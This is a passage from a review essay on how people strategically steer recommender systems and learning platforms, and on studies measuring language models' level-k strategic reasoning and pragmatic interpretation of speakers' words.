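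The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. Half had learned at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. The rest believed the researchers were studying the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. The remaining third received no such information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups could not come from the songs.

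People who thought the algorithm was tracking likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time. People without this information fell in between. Those expecting personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who weren't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time on average, as if giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

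The participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group gave fewer ratings than the uninformed group, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. They add that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. This defence is reasonable, but if participants were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations from it, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people already believed, from other services, that ratings count for more than listening time.

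Participants also described how they use their own accounts. During the study, one gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy so that the service won't flood them with similar ones. A literal agent would misjudge both kinds of listener. The thumbs-up works like the "40" in the kitchen, since it is false as a statement about the song but useful for getting the right recommendations.

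Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants clearly described such strategies, but this figure is unreliable. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The experiment compares group averages, so it can't provide a better estimate of how many individuals were strategic.

People also steer in different ways. The prospect of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants, whose ratings and other clicks seemed to increase more. An informant model fitted to one age group could therefore be wrong about the other. Services can also misjudge a new algorithm that gets more likes, because users may prefer its suggestions or may be working harder to correct it.

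### Thinking further ahead than other users

Many platforms train one model on all their users' data. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) applies level-k reasoning to the users of such a platform. Level-0 users report their data unchanged. Level-1 users adjust their data to suit the current model. Level-2 users expect everyone else to act at level 1, predict the model that will result, and adjust their data to suit that model. The platform retrains on the data it receives without accounting for why users sent it.

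Suppose a platform publishes the average of the numbers that its many users report, and that everyone's true number is 30. Each user pays a charge equal to her report times the published figure. She also dislikes misreporting, as much as she would dislike paying a further charge equal to the square of the difference between her report and 30. Her best report is then 30 minus half the figure she expects the platform to publish.

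If the published figure starts at 30, level-1 users report 15, which becomes the next figure. The figure then moves to 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. Level-2 users foresee the drop to 15 and immediately report 22.5, and the figure continues to 20.6 and 20.2. One retraining with level-2 users has the same effect as two with level-1 users. In both cases the figure settles at 20, where each user loses 20 × 20 + 10² = 500, so nobody ends up better off.

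Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a share α_k of the users reason at level k, then after t retrainings the model's distance from its final state is at most

(Σ α_k · c^k)^t

times what it was at the start. The number c depends on how strongly users react to the model and on the shape of the platform's loss function, and has to be below 1. Larger values of k make the sum smaller, so the model settles sooner, but it settles in the same place with any mixture of levels. Simulations with credit data, in which applicants could alter three of ten features, agreed with both results. Thinking further ahead may still bring a temporary advantage while the model is changing.

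The gain disappears because each user is too small to affect the model and can only predict it. When an informant has her own assistant, its next estimate depends on her alone. The woman in the kitchen can therefore reach the right answer with a single "40", whereas plainly saying "30" would take several corrections. So the theorem doesn't show that looking ahead is pointless for someone correcting a personal agent.

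Users of a shared model can gain some of this control by acting together. In the illustration, if they all agree to report 15, each loses only 450. But once the published figure is 15, any one of them would do better to report 22.5, so something must keep them to the agreement. Zhu and colleagues find that coordination brings no benefit when the users' aims are exactly the same as the platform's or exactly opposed to them, but can bring a large benefit when the aims partly overlap. For example, if the platform wants accurate predictions and the users want particular predictions, the users can all report the labels they want predicted, and the platform will learn to predict those labels.

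Groups can also overshoot. In another simulation, some users altered their data to move the model towards a target, using strategies designed for a group of 30%, 50% or 80% of the relevant population. Each strategy worked best at about the size it was designed for. If more people joined, the group pushed the model past the target, because each member was still exaggerating to make up for people who had been expected to stay out. The same thing happens in the kitchen example when the informant says "40" to an agent that takes her literally.

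## Language models as interpreters of an informant

People now give AI agents most of their instructions in ordinary language, which a language model has to interpret. The model has no table for a literal listener and no routine for solving the informant's planning problem unless a developer adds them. Without these, researchers can only estimate the model's depth of recursive reasoning from its behaviour, as they do with people.

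A model might answer questions about nested beliefs correctly but not use that ability in a game. It might reason to a certain depth in a game and still take a user's words at face value. A model is a pragmatic agent only if it treats those words as chosen for their effect on it. So far, there is good evidence that models can answer questions about nested beliefs, mixed evidence that they use this ability in games, and little evidence that they use it to interpret users.

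*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) describes an earlier test by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 could handle questions about second- to sixth-order beliefs. GPT-3.5 struggled with simpler questions about false beliefs after trivial changes in wording, though people fail some altered questions too. These questions come with a story that sets out the beliefs, so answering them is easier than working out a move in a game.

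### Estimating levels from play

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, had six models play 15 two-player games for 30 rounds each. They fitted a level-k model to the choices, and also a cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to all the lower levels. These are the average levels they estimated:

| Model | Level-k | Level-k, with record of past rounds | Level-k, after advice | Cognitive hierarchy |
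|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Most of these averages are at or below the low end of the one to two steps that Camerer and colleagues reported for people. But the estimates depend on the method. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest level in the first column, and GPT-4o does in the last.

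Every model's level-k estimate rose when it could see the earlier rounds. This may not mean that the models reasoned more deeply, because a player can also adjust to what would have worked in the previous round, as Nagel's participants seemed to do. Before some games, the models could discuss the rules and their strategy with an adviser, another model of the same type. This lowered the estimate for every model except DeepSeek-V3.

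Some of the games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, reveal little about depth because every level above 0 makes the same choice.

### When a model may already know the answer

A model may also have learned the solution to a famous game from its training data. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed about 18 in a guessing game where people guessed about 37. If the target is two thirds of the average, 18 is about two and a half steps down from 50. But textbooks explain this game and its solution. Teo argued in the earlier *Divergent Minds* that in such cases a model retrieves and recombines worked solutions rather than computing an answer from the payoffs. If so, a low guess is poor evidence of how the model would reason about an unfamiliar opponent.

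Liu and colleagues argue that their classic games pose no such problem, since each name covers many games with different payoffs. They also generated 11 of their 15 games at random. But Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two recent studies that make the worry more serious. Nie and colleagues found that models did much worse on games with randomly drawn payoffs than on named games. When Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of known games, models kept playing the standard strategy even though the equilibrium had changed.

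Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games with unfamiliar payoffs in which each level has its own action. In many existing games, different levels share an action. Suppose two players each claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims a certain bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else. A level-2 player then claims the original bundle, which makes her indistinguishable from the level-0 player.

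In Zhang and Sarkar's undercutting game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. She gets a bonus of 24 if she asked for exactly 2 less than her opponent, or 8 if she asked for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. They adapted the game from a well-known one, changing the numbers so that the published solution no longer works.

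A model could still do well just by subtracting 2 from the answer each time. A game for five players in a ring prevents this. Each player chooses a number up to 20 and earns bonuses for being 3 below one neighbour or 7 above the other. From level 0 upwards, the right choices are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gives the wrong answer at level 4.

### Playing at a given level

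Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on these two games, an auction in which every bidder pays, and a game in which two players demand shares of 20 points. In some trials, they told the model its opponent's level. In others, it saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. A choice was correct only if it was exactly one level above the opponent's. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the model knew the level, followed by the percentage when it saw past moves:

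| Model | Undercutting | Auction | Demands | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

Three of the models were usually right when told the opponent's level, even though the correct choice was sometimes as high as level 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only about half the time, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. Its individual steps were correct, but it stopped one step too early above level 4, where the descriptions of the opponent changed from words to a stated level. The model may have played at the stated level instead of one above it.

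The very low scores in the demand game may reflect how answers were scored more than the models' ability. If the two demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80% of her demand and the other gets nothing. The simulated opponents made softmax choices, so they did not always play the move for their level. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-1 opponent asks for 68 about 96% of the time in the undercutting game, but demands 19 only about 41% of the time in the demand game. Most of its other demands are slightly lower. Against this mixture, demanding 15 gets about 10.5 points on average, while demanding 18 gets about 5.9. Yet only 18 counts as correct, so a model that played well against the opponent's actual record would get no credit.

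When the opponent's level was available to the models, their stated reasoning agreed closely with their actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the move predicted for the opponent from each written chain of reasoning, without seeing the final choice. The depth implied by this prediction nearly always matched the depth of the action.

When the models saw past moves instead, their stated and chosen depths sometimes differed. Against level-0 opponents, the models predicted the opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. They identified level-9 opponents almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials of the undercutting game they asked for 70 instead of the correct 50. With noisier records, the stated and chosen depths did not match at any level. Agreement between them doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the choice, and Zhang and Sarkar claim only that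 the two are consistent.

The models also did better with past moves when their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 40% in these trials and 19% in the rest. Zhang and Sarkar add that the better models reasoned this way more often, but their figures don't seem to support this. Sonnet was the most accurate overall, at about 21% compared with 17% or 18% for the other three models, but it reasoned this way least often, in only 6% of trials.

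These results are good evidence that some current models can reason to a high level when someone tells them which level is needed. They don't show what level a model would choose for itself. That choice matters more with an informant, who usually won't announce how deeply she is reasoning.

### Does a model change its level during a game?

Teo tested whether models adjust as a game goes on, using six models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In a single round of the guessing game, each model kept giving the same one or two guesses, while people's guesses are spread out. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. That guess is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100, so the model's level depends on where the count starts.

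In the repeated game, four players each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the data Teo used for comparison, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Even when Teo pointed out the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, although nobody could reward it for this. It did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a contribution level for the general kind of game and then keeps it.

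But contributions are a poor measure of a player's level. A player who cares only about her own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever she expects the others to do, so a steady contribution may just reflect a willingness to cooperate. The finding also may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

### Completing an instruction

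An informant's instruction is usually part of a shared task, and she may leave out whatever she thinks is obvious. Saad and colleagues tested this in a grid of doors, keys and gems. A simulated person walks part of the way to a gem and then asks the agent for help. In one scenario, she stands by a red door and asks for a red key, but two red doors are between her and the gem, so the agent should bring two keys. Eight of the 20 instructions were clear, and the other 12 were incomplete or ambiguous.

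The 52 human participants, playing the agent, identified the person's goal 80% of the time. Given a prompt with nearly the same information, GPT-4o did so 50% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Gemma-3-27B 5%. Adding seven worked examples and some extra rules to the prompt raised these figures to 85%, 80% and 30%. It also raised the share of GPT-4o's plans that were correctly ordered from 25% to 75%, compared with 71% for people. Each model answered each scenario only once per prompt, so GPT-4o's lead over people in identifying the goal amounts to about one scenario.

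The extra rules told the models to infer which gem the person wanted from her movements and the grid, even if her instruction was unclear. The comparison therefore shows that two of the models could make these inferences with coaching, but people needed less.

This task doesn't distinguish a literal agent from a pragmatic one. An agent could solve the two-door example by assuming that the person is walking towards the gem she wants, without considering why she chose those words. Saad and colleagues say that understanding a cooperating partner's unclear instructions often requires only reasoning about that partner's immediate goals.

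### Reading words as a speaker's choice

The speech act equations allow a more direct test, because L1's conclusions must follow from S1's choices. If a speaker would never say a sentence in a certain situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assertion and Belief* with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox.

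The 12 models tested were Claude Haiku 5.5 and various sizes of Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4. Overall, like people, the models judged these sentences more sensible than outright contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. When the speaker was a student who read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and added her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 with reasoning mode on.

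Zheng and colleagues then obtained each model's speaker and listener separately. For the speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 situations. For the listener, it rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation, given each sentence. The two sets of ratings agreed about the paradoxical sentence in every situation for only three models with reasoning off and only one with reasoning on.

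Most of the mismatches were situations that the listener considered possible even though the speaker would not have said the sentence in them. In one, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but she believes it isn't. Most of the models' speakers would just say that it isn't safe, but their listeners thought that someone who said "It is safe, but I don't believe it" might well be in this situation. Depending on the model family, 2% to 34% of the situations that the speaker ruled out produced such a mismatch with reasoning off, and 27% to 58% did with reasoning on.

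The models may have been recalling the puzzle instead of reasoning about Robin. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

However, Zheng and colleagues sorted the ratings into possible and impossible, which may exaggerate the mismatch. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that Robin would say the sentence if she distrusts good evidence, and a 50% probability if she is reading aloud. If it also rates distrust as 50 times as common as reading aloud, the two explanations are equally likely once she has said it. Under a cut-off that treats 1% as impossible, this sensible conclusion would count as an error. Zheng and colleagues also note that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

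An agent also has to judge how strong an inference should be. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared three models with 371 people who read short dialogues and rated one of the speakers. In one dialogue, Jamie tells either an insurance agent or a curious friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People rated precise speakers as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision.

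All three models got the direction of all ten such effects right, but not their size. The table gives the average of |model's effect ÷ human effect − 1|, so 0 is a perfect match:

| Model | Plain prompt | Consider alternative wordings | Consider knowledge and motives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

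Two of the models became less accurate when prompted to consider what else the speaker could have said, but considerably more accurate when asked why she might have chosen her words. In the speech act model, a listener draws too strong a conclusion if it overestimates β, which represents how carefully the speaker chose her words. Thinking of other reasons for her wording may have led the models to assume less care. Mühlenbernd cautions that the prompts are not equivalent to speech act inference.

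In both studies, the model judges what a person in a story has said. Neither shows whether a model assumes that its own user chose her message by anticipating how the model would interpret it, so there is still little evidence that language models act as pragmatic agents.

### Adding explicit inference

Developers can use the language model only to describe the situation and leave the inference to a separate program. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. The model turns written rules and pictures into a formal description of the world and of a person acting in it. A planning program then calculates how likely the person's actions would be under each possible combination of goals and beliefs, assuming softmax choice, and applies Bayes' rule.

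Ying and colleagues compared the system's judgements with people's on nine measures. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and the observer infers what she wants and where she believes the trucks are. The full system's correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. When Gemini produced the same kind of formal description and drew the conclusions itself, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The explicit calculation raised the correlation by between 0.22 and 0.85, depending on the measure.

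OpenAI's o3, a stronger model working without the planning program, had correlations between 0.33 and 0.81. It was slightly ahead of the full system on three of the nine measures, so explicit inference may add less as models improve. The full system did much better under one unusual set of rules for a maze game, in which a key could open more than one door, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.52 for o3. Under the two other unusual sets of rules, o3 did about as well or slightly better. In one maze, the player walks towards a key. Under the usual rules, this suggests she wants a particular gem, but if she can reuse keys, the same route fits two gems equally well. The ratings from people and the full system reflected this, while the other models rated a single gem as the most likely.

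All of these tasks took place on simple grids, and the system needed a full statement of the rules. The planning program also assumes that the person is simply pursuing her goals, so the system is a literal agent. To make it pragmatic, a developer would have to give the imagined person a model of the system's inferences. This extra layer helped Pu and colleagues' pragmatic programs, but they only had to choose from a fixed set of patterns or expressions, whereas a user can ask a language model for almost anything.
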